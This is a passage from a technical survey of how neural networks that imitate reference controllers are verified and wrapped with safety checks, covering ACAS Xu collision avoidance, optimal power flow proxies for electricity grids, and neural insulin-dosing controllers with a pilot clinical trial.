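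The 2.3 per cent is not a collision rate, because the points are not weighted by how often they occur in traffic and the model assumes that both aircraft fly straight when seen from above and that the pilot keeps following the first advisory. The real system issues a new advisory every second and would have corrected itself in time in many of the counterexamples. Jeannin and colleagues add that their safe regions are probably too strict, particularly for "clear of conflict", and raise some false alarms. They also left out the adjustments that the system makes in flight, for example near the ground.

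Even so, the result undermines any argument that a network is safe because it matches its table. The optimisation behind ACAS X minimises an expected cost that gives heavy weight to collisions but also counts needless alerts. It was not designed to exclude every collision, and a perfect copy of the table would have the same errors.

Jeannin and colleagues propose, among other uses for their safe regions, checking each advisory in flight and replacing any that fails with a safe one. That would be a safety wrapper in the sense of the Simplex architecture, and it would work equally well around a network or a table. A wrapper that instead uses stored table entries where the network is unreliable, as in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), can correct the network's departures from the table but not the table's own mistakes.

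## Aircraft collision avoidance: a safety net for the regions where the network fails

If engineers know where a network differs from its table, they can keep the table for those places and use the network everywhere else. Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021) developed this design for ACAS Xu in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*. Their controller combines neural networks with an extract of the original table, which they call the safety net. A check module decides which of the two gives the advisory, so it acts as the monitor and the extract as the fallback. Unlike a Simplex wrapper, this one enforces agreement with the table rather than a minimum distance between aircraft.

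### Training a network to memorise

Damour and colleagues trained and tested their network on the whole table, because the table is finite and fully known. Developers normally hold back some data for testing, to check for overfitting, in which a network memorises its training examples and may do badly on new ones. Damour and colleagues encouraged overfitting because the closer the network came to memorising the table, the less the safety net had to store. Aircraft also fly through states between the table's grid points, where memorising the table gives no assurance, so the researchers needed a separate proof for those states.

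*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* selects two networks that predict the score of every advisory. Regular50 has six hidden layers of 50 neurons, like the earlier ACAS Xu networks, and decreasing128 has four that narrow from 128 neurons to 16. The paper reports that they agreed with the table in 95.4 and 95.8 per cent of cases, respectively.

Accuracy fell as the intruder came closer. Beyond 10,000 ft, the table's advisory is "clear of conflict" 95 per cent of the time, so even a network that always gave this advisory would usually be right there. Below 5,000 ft, only 15 per cent of the advisories are "clear of conflict", while 38 per cent are strong left and 36 per cent strong right. The table's scores also jump from 0 to 15,000 over a short distance in this region, and a small network tends to smooth out such jumps. At very short range, the scores of the alternatives are almost equal.

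### Proving agreement box by box

The grid lines of the table divide the space of possible inputs into boxes. With both aircraft's speeds fixed, a box covers a small range of distances, directions and headings. Damour and colleagues list the advisories that the table gives at the corners of each box. The network passes if every advisory it can give anywhere in the box is on that list:

decisions NN(b) ⊆ decisions LUT(b),

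where b is the box, NN the network and LUT the lookup table. If the table gives strong left at every corner, for example, the network must give strong left throughout the box. In 87 per cent of the boxes the list contains just one advisory.

The proof has two stages. First, a program called DeepPoly calculates a set that is guaranteed to contain every output the network can produce for inputs in the box, but may also contain others. Suppose the weighted sum x entering a ReLU neuron lies between −1 and 3. DeepPoly replaces the bent line of the neuron's output with the area between two straight lines, y = x below and y = 0.75(x + 1) above. At x = 0 the neuron outputs 0, but the approximation allows anything from 0 to 0.75. DeepPoly carries these limits through all the layers. The box passes if the right advisory still has the best score in the worst case. Otherwise it stays undecided, because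 the approximation may be too loose.

In the second stage, the researchers give the undecided boxes to two exact solvers, Planet and Katz and colleagues' Reluplex. DeepPoly took 14 to 16 minutes per network for all 304,000 boxes, while the exact solvers took 63 hours for the earlier ACAS Xu network and 48 and 56 hours for the two new ones. DeepPoly quickly settled areas where the scores are far apart. The difficult boxes were mainly those in which the system orders a turn.

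All this work happens before the flight. In the air, the check module finds the current box once a second and looks up whether it is one of the failed ones. If it is, the controller uses the stored table entries. Otherwise, it uses the network.

Each failed box takes 24 bytes, enough for the coordinates of two opposite corners, and storing the table's scores for the box would add to this. The earlier network needed 974 kB, or about 40,600 failed boxes (13 per cent). The sources disagree about the two new networks. Damour and colleagues give 4.1 kB for regular50 and 4.0 kB for decreasing128, or about 170 boxes each. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* attributes 162 kB and 39 kB to the same study, or about 6,750 and 1,625 boxes.

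The larger figures fit the networks' accuracy better. Where a network differs from the table at a grid point, at least one of the boxes that meet there will usually fail, and each failed box can account for at most eight such points, one at each corner. An error rate of 4 per cent over some 300,000 points should therefore produce well over a thousand failed boxes, unless the networks are much more accurate at the two chosen speeds than elsewhere. Even 162 kB is very little compared with a 4 GB table.

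### How far the proof reaches

The system's outputs are certain to match the table's only in boxes with a single advisory, although Damour and colleagues write that the outputs will be exactly the same. In the other 13 per cent of boxes, the network may give any advisory on the list. If the table gives strong left at some corners and strong right at others, the network passes even if it gives strong right at a point where the table would give strong left. Either turn may be safe, but the proof does not establish that. One permitted difference can also put the aircraft on a course it would not have taken if it had followed the table.

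The proof also covers only a small part of the operating domain. It applies to aircraft without vertical separation, with the ownship at 438 ft/s and the intruder at 414 ft/s (about 260 and 245 knots). The researchers justify these speeds as the worst case most of the time, since the decisions are similar when an aircraft flies more slowly. This approximation is plausible but unproven, and it leaves out faster aircraft, such as the intruders in three of Bak and Tran's four collisions.

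Covering the full range of speeds takes 36.8 million boxes, 121 times as many. The paper prints the number as 36,784.10⁶, with a French decimal comma, which is easy to misread as 36.8 billion. Pagetti (2023), in *CertifAI*, a talk by one of Damour's co-authors, gives the number as 36 million and reports results for four networks:

| Network | Two fixed speeds: boxes proved | Time | All speeds: boxes proved | Time |
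|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex NN | 84% | 5 days | none reported | more than a year |
| Adversarial | 94% | 17 hours | 93.4% | 29 days |
| Corner | 90% | 32 hours | none reported | more than a month |
| Deellip | 92% | 26 minutes | 92.9% | 3 days |

The proof is therefore feasible at all speeds for a suitable network. The network that was fastest to verify has the same name as a software library for networks whose output can change only at a limited rate, which presumably keeps the estimated output ranges tight. But the safety net becomes much larger, because even the best network leaves 2.4 million boxes unproved. A five-dimensional box takes 40 bytes in the same format, so the coordinates alone would need about 97 MB, about thirty times the size of the original 45 networks. The total would still be far smaller than the table.

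### The table as the requirement

A network that agreed completely with the table would keep the table's faults. It could also lose helpful differences, such as the earlier turns that Julian and colleagues believe partly explain their network's lower collision rate. A safety net replaces any departure from the table that breaks the box rule, whether or not the departure is dangerous.

Damour and colleagues argue that the table is the requirement. It belongs to a standard that the aviation authorities have recognised, so a developer who replaces it needs to show that the replacement behaves the same way. They consider this a better basis for certification than the ten properties that Katz and colleagues checked, which have no explicit link to the standard. This division of work is reasonable, because the people who compress a table should not have to justify its design again. However, the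 safety of the whole system then depends on the evidence for the table, and the box proof adds nothing to that evidence.

In addition to the proof, the researchers present an assurance case, a structured argument with 120 elements that links each claim to its evidence. One element is a "defeater", a reason why a claim might be false. Here the reason is that conformity with standardised data may not be enough, since nobody can trace a network's output back to a written requirement. In response, the researchers developed simulation tests that compare how the new design and the real table behave in all kinds of encounters. These tests can show whether small permitted differences build up over time, but they would not reveal an error that both designs share.

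They also planned a reachability analysis, which calculates all the states the aircraft could reach under the controller. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) describes a method for this and uses ACAS Xu as its example. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues, 2022) develops the assurance case further, following a draft industry standard for machine learning in aviation.

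### Open-source safety nets

*Towards Certifiable AI in Aviation* (Christensen, Zaeske and colleagues, 2024) presents a safety net for openCAS, an open-source implementation of ACAS X. The safety net stores a table of the individual grid points where a network fails, rather than boxes. The paper also proposes a general file format for such tables and methods for searching them quickly in flight. A program called Advisory Viewer maps the networks' advisories for any two inputs and redraws the map at once when the user changes another input, so that inspectors can look for irregular patterns. The researchers describe the result as a framework for "100 % assurance" of small neural networks.

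*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), by researchers at the German Aerospace Center, is the most detailed study so far and the first to publish its networks, tables and code. Damour and colleagues had not disclosed enough for others to repeat their work. The new study covers two simplified systems, HorizontalCAS for turns and VerticalCAS for climbs and descents. The researchers tried networks of different sizes and types, trained each five times, ran the trained networks on every grid point and stored the points each network got wrong. Networks with three to five hidden layers of 50 to 100 neurons worked best.

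Training the network to predict only the best advisory, instead of all the scores, reduced the typical share of stored points at least tenfold. Damour and colleagues had found the opposite, but they tried this training with only one network shape, which they had designed for predicting scores.

The last row of the following table, calculated for comparison, gives the space needed to store the best advisory for every grid point directly, at one byte each.

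| | HorizontalCAS | VerticalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored points | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Networks and stored points together | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Every advisory stored directly | 2.05 MiB | 34.8 MiB |

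The paper compares its safety nets with the 4 GiB that a table for ACAS X would need, and reports savings of almost three orders of magnitude for the horizontal system and slightly more than one for the vertical system. But that table covers far more states. A plain list of advisories for the same grid points would produce identical outputs at less than half the size of the horizontal safety net and about a sixth of the vertical one, so the neural networks save no memory at this scale. The researchers estimate that a more compact file format would cut the vertical system to about 20 MiB, but storing each advisory in four bits, which is enough to distinguish all nine, would also cut the plain list to 17.4 MiB.

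The guarantee is also weaker than Damour and colleagues' in one respect, because it holds only at the grid points. In flight, the system rounds each state to the nearest grid point, whereas the original tables interpolate between points. The horizontal grid has points at 2,000 and 3,000 ft, so the system treats an intruder at 2,400 ft as if it were at 2,000 ft. Grid directions are 9 degrees apart. The paper's claim of 100 per cent correct outputs refers to the rounded states. It does not establish how well the rounded advisories avoid collisions, and the study includes no closed-loop tests. Rounding of this kind did, however, make Bak and Tran's backward search practical.

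Both simplified systems leave out much of the real problem. HorizontalCAS, for example, fixes both aircraft at 200 ft/s, while the standard covers speeds up to 600 knots. The researchers estimate that a table for the full vertical system would have about 130 million points per network, 32 times as many as theirs, and warn against treating the sizes they report as estimates for a certified product. If the networks failed at the same share of points, storing those points would take about 7 GiB in the current format, more than the 4 GiB table the networks are supposed to replace. At the 17 bytes per point that the researchers consider possible, it would take a little over 400 MiB, compared with the 512 MB of memory in the flight management computers the paper cites.

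## Power grids: networks that imitate an optimal power flow solver

Optimal power flow is the problem of finding the cheapest generator settings that meet electricity demand without exceeding the grid's limits. Grid operators solve it to run electricity markets, control the grid and plan new lines. Because they have to solve it again whenever demand changes, researchers train neural networks to imitate the solver, which is then the reference system. Unlike ACAS Xu, the solver has no finite table of outputs that engineers could compare with the network entry by entry, because demand can take any value at hundreds of places at once.

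### What the solver calculates

A grid consists of buses, the points where lines, generators and consumers connect. The solver takes in the demand at every bus and chooses the output g of each generator so as to minimise the total cost,

c1·g1 + c2·g2 + …,

where c is a generator's cost per megawatt-hour. The answer has to satisfy two kinds of constraint. Equalities must hold exactly. The main one is power balance, which means that the power entering each bus equals the power leaving it. Inequalities set limits, such as a generator's maximum output, the power a line can carry and the permitted range of voltages.

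The AC version of the optimal power flow problem uses the full nonlinear equations for alternating current. These cover active power, which does useful work, and reactive power, which flows back and forth and affects the voltage. The DC version is a linear approximation that treats voltage magnitude as constant everywhere. It is much easier to solve but cannot reveal voltage violations.

A single DC problem takes little time to solve even for a large grid, but planners and risk analysts have to solve many of them. Planners simulate several years at a time, and risk analysts run thousands of scenarios for wind, sun and demand. *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* (Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck, 2025) gives the example of one day in hourly steps with 10,000 scenarios, which makes 240,000 problems. For a grid with 9,241 buses, a conventional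 solver needed 711 seconds on 24 processors, and the paper's neural networks needed 0.64 seconds on a graphics processor.

### An example with two generators

Suppose generator 1 is cheap but can produce at most 80 MW, and generator 2 is expensive. Demand d is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 100 MW. The solver uses generator 1 alone up to 80 MW and takes the rest from generator 2. A network with a single ReLU neuron has learned almost the same rule:

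g1 = d − 0.9·max(0, d − 80)

g2 = 0.9·max(0, d − 80)

The two outputs always add up to d, so the network satisfies the power balance exactly. But above 80 MW, it assigns only 90 per cent of the excess to generator 2, so generator 1 exceeds its limit by 0.1(d − 80) MW. Demand is above 80 MW a fifth of the time, and the violation then averages 1 MW, so the average over all demands is 0.2 MW. The worst violation is 2 MW, at d = 100.

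Clipping g1 to 80 MW, the obvious repair, satisfies the inequality constraint but violates the equality constraint that generation must match demand. At d = 100, the generators then produce 80 and 18 MW, leaving 2 MW of demand unmet. A proper repair also has to raise generator 2 to 20 MW, and in a real grid that change alters the flow on the lines, which have their own limits.

### Finding the worst violation

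With one input, an engineer can find the worst case by trying d = 100. Random testing works less well with many inputs. A common test grid with 118 buses has 99 loads. If the worst violation occurred only when every load was in the top tenth of its range, and the loads varied independently, a random sample would land there with probability 10^(−99).

Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, replaced sampling with a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. Each ReLU neuron gets one such variable, b, which is 1 when the neuron is on. In the example, the neuron's input x = d − 80 lies between −80 and 20. Its output z has to satisfy

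z ≥ 0, z ≥ x, z ≤ 20b, z ≤ x + 80(1 − b).

These conditions force z to be 0 if b = 0 and to equal x if b = 1. The program then maximises the violation, d − 0.9z − 80. With the neuron off, there is no violation because demand is at most 80 MW. With the neuron on, the violation is 0.1(d − 80), which reaches 2 MW at d = 100. A completed search gives the exact worst violation and the input that causes it. If the search runs out of time, it still gives an upper limit on the violation.

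Venzke and colleagues applied the method to DC networks for seven grids with 9 to 300 buses. Each network had three hidden layers of 50 neurons, and each load could vary between 60 and 100 per cent of its maximum. The following table shows three of the grids, with results averaged over five trained networks:

| Grid | Limits | Average violation in the test set | Worst in 100,000 samples | Proven worst |
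|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | generators | 0.24 MW | 4.2 MW | 23.7 MW |
| 57 buses | lines | 0.00 MW | 0.0 MW | 0.0 MW |
| 118 buses | generators | 8.21 MW | 149.4 MW | 997.8 MW |
| 118 buses | lines | 1.35 MW | 15.6 MW | 510.8 MW |
| 300 buses | generators | 15.33 MW | 474.5 MW | 3,658.5 MW |
| 300 buses | lines | 96.13 MW | 692.7 MW | 3,449.3 MW |

The worst generator violation in the 118-bus grid is about equal to the output of a large nuclear reactor, or almost a quarter of the grid's maximum demand. The largest violation found by sampling was less than half that size, even though the samples included all the training data. For the 57-bus grid, the method proved that no demand in the permitted range makes the neural network overload a line.

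Many of the worst cases fail in the same way. The network predicts the output of every generator except one, the slack generator, which supplies whatever power is missing. This guarantees power balance, but the errors in the other predictions add up at the slack generator. The slack generator had the worst generator violation in 18 of 35 networks, and in 24 of 35 the most overloaded line was directly connected to it.

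The worst violations also occurred at the edge of the range of demands. When Venzke and colleagues narrowed the range from 60–100 per cent to 68–92 per cent, the worst violations in three grids fell to less than a fifth of their original size. Engineers can therefore reduce these violations by training a network on a wider range of demands than it will meet in service.

The calculation took about five minutes per network on a laptop, but it becomes much harder in three situations:

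- **Larger networks.** Every neuron adds another 0–1 variable. Cho, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Neural Approximations for Bilevel Adversarial Problems in Power Grids*, warn that networks sized for large grids make the program burdensome. Venzke and colleagues kept theirs manageable by setting 80 per cent of the weights to zero.
- **Questions about cost.** To find how far the network's cost can exceed the minimum, the program has to include the conditions for the cheapest solution. Venzke and colleagues could not solve this version within three hours for 162 or 300 buses. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies*, studied the question for grids of up to 1,354 buses with a limit of six hours, and found that wider ranges of demand are harder to verify.
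- **The AC equations.** They make the program nonlinear. Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis (2022), in *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow*, cite an earlier attempt to find the worst line violation in a 39-bus grid, which did not finish within five hours.

CROWN is a faster method that doesn't need the 0–1 variables because, like DeepPoly, it encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. In the example, the lower line can be z = αx for any α between 0 and 1. With α = 0, the lower line allows the neuron to output 0 even at d = 100, so CROWN can only show that the violation is at most 20 MW. With α = 1, it gives the exact maximum of 2 MW.

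CROWN's upper bound on the violation is never too low, but it can be many times too high. The competition winner α,β-CROWN tightens this bound by searching for the best slopes of its linear bounds before splitting the problem into cases.

### Training against the worst case

CROWN is fast enough to run during training. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, use it to calculate an upper limit on the worst violation of each constraint, and add the average of these limits to the training loss. The limits cover the whole range of demand, whereas ordinary training penalises violations only at the demands in the training data. To handle the AC equations, they also place linear upper and lower limits on the products of voltage and current.

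They compared two designs on grids with 57, 118, 300 and 793 buses. The power network predicts the active power and voltage of each generator, and a conventional power flow calculation then computes the rest of the grid's state. The voltage network predicts the voltage at every bus, and simple arithmetic then gives all currents and power flows. All the networks had three hidden layers, with 75 to 100 neurons per layer in the power networks and 100 to 250 in the voltage networks.

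After training the networks, the researchers used α,β-CROWN to compute upper bounds on the worst violations, with a time limit of 100 or 300 seconds. The next table shows the results for the voltage networks. In each cell, the first number is for ordinary training and the second is for training against the worst case. Values are in "per unit", meaning relative to a reference value. The reference for voltage is the nominal voltage, and the reference for power is usually 100 MW in such test grids.

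| Grid | Active power of generators: worst in 5,000 test samples | Active power of generators: proven limit | Line flow: proven limit | Voltage: proven limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 0.10 → 0.30 | 68.89 → 0.73 | 10.96 → 0.00 | 3.44 → 0.13 |
| 118 buses | 1.21 → 1.48 | 70.98 → 2.32 | 8.25 → 0.61 | 1.32 → 0.38 |
| 300 buses | 3.80 → 3.70 | 171.85 → 17.20 | 5.28 → 0.71 | 2.73 → 0.37 |
| 793 buses | 0.75 → 0.76 | 3,820 → 4.66 | 38.33 → 2.12 | 53.0 → 0.35 |

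The proven limits on violations fell sharply, but the violations themselves may not have. A proven limit of 3,820 corresponds to almost thirty times the demand of the entire grid. Giraud and colleagues attribute such values mainly to loose enclosures and to the time limit, which stopped the search early. In the test samples, the worst violation of the generators' active power limits hardly changed for the two larger grids and rose for the two smaller ones. For the 793-bus grid, the true worst case was between 0.75 and 3,820 after ordinary training and is between 0.76 and 4.66 with the method, so it may have fallen or risen. Engineers can clearly prove more about the networks this method produces, which is valuable in itself.

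The researchers say they verified all operational constraints, meaning that they calculated a limit on how far each could be violated. Only a few of these limits are zero, including the one for line flows in the 57-bus grid, where no demand in the range can cause an overload. A voltage that might be 0.35 outside its permitted range is far from safe, since operators normally keep voltages within 5 or 10 per cent of the nominal value. The researchers concede that this figure may have to fall further before widespread use. They are less concerned about the generators, because an operator can clip generator settings to the permitted range. But clipping can leave demand unmet, as the example with two generators shows, so the operator would then have to recheck the balance and the line flows.

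With the new training, the power networks' accuracy on cost stayed the same, and their training time changed by no more than 10 per cent. The voltage networks took 12 to 42 per cent longer to train, and the largest needed 28 hours instead of 20. Their accuracy on cost changed by between −2.0 and +1.4 percentage points.

Power balance also got worse in the largest grid. The voltages a network predicts always describe a possible state of the grid, but for a slightly different demand from the real one. At individual loads in the 793-bus grid, the match with the real demand fell from 89.5 to 84.9 per cent for active power and from 81.7 to 72.0 per cent for reactive power. These errors partly cancel out, so the match for active power across the whole grid was 98.7 per cent, still outside the 1 per cent tolerance that Giraud and colleagues set themselves. The errors arise partly because some lines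 have a very low impedance, so a tiny voltage difference drives a large current through them. In the paper's example, a voltage error of 0.01 produces a current error of about 50, both in per unit.

### Penalties, completion and projection

Researchers have several other ways of making a network's output obey the constraints. The table compares what each one enforces:

| Method | Power balance | Generator limits | Line and voltage limits |
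|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty in training | encouraged | encouraged | encouraged |
| Completion | exact if the calculation converges | the completed generator can exceed them | not enforced |
| Projection onto all constraints | enforced if the calculation converges | enforced if the calculation converges | enforced if the calculation converges |
| Proportional repair with a solver check (DC) | exact in the DC model | exact | line overloads add to the cost, voltages are not modelled |

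A penalty is a term in the training error that grows with the violation. A network trained with a penalty for departing from known physical equations is called a physics-informed neural network. Iftakher, Golder and colleagues (2025), in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Nonlinear Equality and Inequality Constraints*, and Mohammadi, Budman and Pulsipher (2026), in *PL-KKT-hPINN*, both stress that such a network does not guarantee that the equations hold. Training can leave a small violation in place if that improves the fit elsewhere. Giraud and colleagues penalised violations of every limit when training their ordinary voltage networks, yet in the 300-bus grid a generator still exceeded its limit by 3.80 in a test sample.

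Completion enforces the equalities by having the network predict only some of the variables and solving the equations for the others. The choice of predicted variables can determine whether the solution also respects the generator limits. If the network in the example predicts g2 = 18 MW, completion gives g1 = 82 MW, which exceeds its 80 MW limit. If the network predicts g1 = 82 MW and the program clips that to 80 MW, completion gives g2 = 20 MW, which is correct.

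Giraud and colleagues' power network is a completion method for the AC equations. It met 100 per cent of demand at every load, but was only 40 to 140 times faster than the conventional solver, compared with 6,780 to 60,397 times for the voltage network. Completion also did not prevent overloaded lines. In the 300-bus grid, the worst line violation in the test samples was 1.20 after ordinary training and 1.77 after training against the worst case. The worst-case training could not include the line limits because CROWN cannot handle the repeated steps of a power flow calculation. DC3, described in *Unsupervised Learning for AC Optimal Power Flow with Fast Physics-Aware Layer* (2026), completes the variables and then adjusts the solution step by step to reduce inequality violations.

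Projection moves the network's output to the nearest point that satisfies the constraints, as a safety filter does with a proposed action. For linear equalities, a fixed formula gives this point. If a network predicts 78 and 18 MW for a demand of 100 MW, projection adds 2 MW to each generator, giving 80 and 20 MW. Inequalities usually require solving a small optimisation problem for every prediction, which uses up some of the time the network saves.

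Projection is much harder with the AC equations because the settings that satisfy them form a curved, irregular set, and finding the nearest point in it can be as difficult as solving the original problem. Iftakher and colleagues, who work on chemical processes, use a form of Newton's method to find a point that satisfies the mathematical conditions for a nearest point. The result obeys the constraints but may not be the closest point, and Newton's method can fail if it starts too far from a solution. Mohammadi and colleagues avoid the repeated steps of Newton's method by dividing the range of inputs into regions and replacing the nonlinear equations with linear ones in each region. Their projection satisfies the linear equations exactly but the original ones only approximately.

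In *Picard-KKT-hPINN*, Lastrucci, Gromotka and colleagues (2025) show that projection can work well when the equations have a suitable form. For a methanol reactor, they hold some predicted variables fixed, which makes the energy balance linear in the rest. Errors in the mass and energy balances fell below 0.001 per cent, and training took about 15 per cent longer. The method enforces only equalities, so it would not keep a generator or a line within its limit.

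*Real-Time Neural Distributed Energy Resources Dispatch with Feasibility Guarantees* (2026) proposes a form of projection for small generators and batteries that needs less computation. A simple rule supplies a point that satisfies the constraints. If the network's output violates them, the program repeatedly halves the line segment between the two points, always keeping an end that satisfies the constraints. The final point may not be the valid point nearest to the network's output, but the paper reports that finding it takes about as long as running the network.

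### A conventional solver as the final check

A dispatch that satisfies every constraint can still be expensive. Klamkin and colleagues note that networks with an average excess cost below 1 per cent can have a worst case above 100 per cent. They therefore check each answer and use a conventional solver as the fallback. *Optimization Learning* (Van Hentenryck, 2025) describes the wider research programme, which combines neural networks with layers that repair or complete their outputs.

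Their system first clips each generator's predicted output to its permitted range. If the total is then too low, it moves every generator the same fraction of the way to its maximum. Suppose generator 2 in the example can produce up to 50 MW. After clipping, generator 1 is at its maximum of 80 MW and generator 2 is at 18 MW, which leaves the total 2 MW short. Generator 2 has 32 MW to spare and generator 1 has none, so each moves 2/32, or one sixteenth, of the way to its maximum. Generator 1 stays at 80 MW and generator 2 rises to 20 MW.

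The system then has to judge the cost without knowing the cheapest solution. A second network predicts prices, from which the system calculates a lower limit on the cost of any valid dispatch. Suppose generator 1 costs €20 per megawatt-hour and generator 2 costs €50. The repaired dispatch costs 80 × 20 + 20 × 50 = €2,600 an hour. At a predicted price of €49 per megawatt-hour, consumers would pay €4,900 an hour and the generators could make a profit of at most 80 × 29 = €2,320. The cost of production is what consumers pay minus the profit, so no valid dispatch can cost less than €2,580. The repaired dispatch is therefore at most 0.8 per cent more expensive than the cheapest one.

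If the excess cost could be larger than the user's tolerance, the conventional solver takes over. Poor price predictions cause unnecessary interventions. At a predicted price of €45, the lower limit is only €2,500, so with a tolerance of 2 per cent the system would reject the dispatch even though it is the cheapest possible.

With a tolerance of 2 per cent, the system was about 1,100 times faster than the solver alone on the 9,241-bus grid. The networks alone are almost exactly as fast, so the solver must have handled very few of the 240,000 problems. With a tolerance of 1 per cent the system was 925 times faster, and with 0.5 per cent it was 64 times faster. Methods that only give the solver a better starting point make it 2 to 25 times faster.

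The guarantee does not depend on the demand resembling the training data, because the system checks every answer separately. Unfamiliar demands would send more problems to the solver and slow the system, but the limit on the excess cost would still hold.

The check depends on the DC model, in which line limits are not strict. Both the networks and the solver may overload a line, which adds 150,000 to the cost for each unit of excess flow. A large overload that the solver could have avoided would normally raise the cost enough to fail the check, but a small one can pass. The check also doesn't cover voltages or reactive power, so an operator would still need an AC calculation before applying the settings to a real grid.

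All these tests are open-loop. They treat every demand as a separate problem, although real generators can change their output only at a limited rate from one period to the next. Giraud and colleagues plan to include these limits in future work. Venzke and colleagues assume that the grid's layout never changes, so their proofs do not apply when a line is out of service.

Venzke, Giraud, Klamkin and their colleagues all used public test grids, and none of their three papers reports a trial with a grid operator. Klamkin and colleagues write that the lack of worst-case guarantees has hindered the widespread adoption of such networks, which does not rule out that some operators already use them. They propose using the networks for planning, risk analysis and market clearing. In planning and risk analysis, an error would distort a forecast, and engineers would have time to find it before it affected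 the grid.

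## Insulin delivery: networks that imitate or replace a dosing controller

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they must inject it or wear a pump. An automated insulin delivery system, also called an artificial pancreas, adjusts the pump's doses throughout the day. Many of these systems choose each dose by solving an optimisation problem. Researchers at the University of Virginia have trained neural networks to imitate the solver, and these networks have controlled insulin doses for human volunteers.

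### Too much insulin cannot be taken back

A sensor under the skin measures glucose, an algorithm calculates a dose, and a pump delivers it, commonly every five minutes. According to *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes*, most current systems predict glucose 30 to 60 minutes ahead, and nearly all still need the user to enter the carbohydrates in each meal. Sensor readings lag behind blood glucose, and insulin takes time to act. *Automated closed-loop control of diabetes* gives these delays as one reason researchers came to prefer predictive algorithms to ones that only react.

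The usual target range for glucose is 70 to 180 mg/dL. Glucose above this range does most of its damage over years, and the system can correct it with more insulin. Glucose far below it can cause a seizure or loss of consciousness the same day. The pump cannot remove insulin it has already delivered, so its strongest safety measure is to switch off, as Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Neural Simplex Architecture*.

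A simple example shows what this means for the recoverable set. Suppose each unit of insulin still active in the body will lower glucose by 50 mg/dL, and glucose must not fall below 70. Ignoring meals and the glucose that the liver releases, switching the pump off is enough only if

glucose − 50 × active insulin ≥ 70.

A person at 120 mg/dL with 1.5 units of insulin active is well within the target range but will drop to 45 even if the pump stops immediately. Only sugar can prevent that, and the pump can't deliver it. At that glucose level, the monitor therefore has to stop the pump once 1 unit is active. If the sensor reads 20 mg/dL too high, or exercise increases the effect of a unit from 50 to 70 mg/dL, the same rule lets glucose fall to 50.

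### Copying a predictive controller

The Virginia controller uses model predictive control. It has a model f of the patient's metabolism, which predicts the next state x from the current state and the dose u. At each decision, a solver looks for the sequence of N doses that minimises

L(x₀, u₀) + … + L(x_{N−1}, u_{N−1}) + M(x_N),

where L and M are costs, for example for glucose away from the target, and the doses have to respect given limits. The pump delivers only the first dose. Five minutes later, the solver starts again with a new measurement. The whole procedure amounts to a function from states to doses, so engineers can run the solver on many states and train a network on the results.

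*Neural Networks for on-chip Model Predictive Control* (Castillo, Pryor and colleagues, 2025) explains why a pump maker might want to replace a dosing controller's solver with a network. A solver needs a varying number of steps, which makes its battery use hard to predict, while a network always does the same short calculation. But the solver is easier to certify, because mathematicians can prove that its answer differs from the ideal dose by less than a stated tolerance. Regulators have largely accepted such proofs, and a trained network does not come with one.

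Ordinary training data makes this worse, because common states dominate it and the network learns rare ones, which may well include the dangerous ones, less accurately. Castillo and colleagues therefore thin out the data. For two states with doses u₁ and u₂, they calculate a distance, which for a single state variable is

J = a(x₁ − x₂)² + b(u₁ − u₂)²,

and keep both only if J exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1, a is 0.01 and b is 100. Two states that are 4 mg/dL apart and call for the same dose have J = 0.16, so one is redundant. If their doses differ by 0.1 units, J is 1.16 and both stay. The data thus becomes denser where the dose changes quickly. Networks trained this way were four times as accurate as those trained conventionally.

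Castillo and colleagues suggest that the method could formally certify the quality of the training data. That would be useful, but it would not certify the network, which can still be wrong at or between the training points. The method also starts from a large collection of recorded or simulated states and cannot add situations missing from it.

### Fifteen people in a hotel

The first clinical trial of such a network compared it with the original controller. *Neural-net Artificial Pancreas (NAP)*, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the trial's registration, describes the design. Fifteen adults with type 1 diabetes stayed in a supervised hotel and used each controller for 18 hours, in random order. Meals and activities were the same both times. Participants and staff knew which controller was running. Boris Kovatchev, director of the Virginia centre, said in the interview *Adding AI Technology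 to Artificial Pancreas Improves Device Efficiency* that the network did not learn during the trial.

The University of Virginia's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* (2024) reports that participants spent 86 per cent of the time in the target range with the network and 87 per cent with the original controller, a difference of about 11 minutes over 18 hours. The network needed a sixth of the original controller's computation. The announcement calls the network safe but gives no figure for time below 70 mg/dL, a secondary outcome that bears more directly on safety than time in range.

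Artificial pancreas designs often include a separate safety module that can reduce a proposed dose when it predicts low blood glucose. Neither the registration nor the announcement lists the safety rules that stayed outside the network in this trial. The results therefore reflect the network combined with whatever checks the research platform applied, and they don't show how often those checks were needed.

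The crossover design works well for comparing average control because it compares each participant with themselves. The similar results are good evidence that the network copied the controller well enough for ordinary days under supervision. The investigators called the study a pilot, too small to test formally whether the network is at least as good as the original controller.

The trial is much weaker evidence about rare events. Fifteen people for 18 hours makes 270 participant-hours with the network. If a given type of dangerous event never occurred in that time, its rate is below one in 90 hours with 95 per cent confidence, by the rule of three. That still allows almost a hundred such events per person per year. Suppose a fault in the network caused one severe low per person every ten years, which would be a serious problem in a device with many thousands of users. The trial would have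 had a 99.7 per cent chance of missing it. Having a 95 per cent chance of seeing one such low would take about 30 participant-years.

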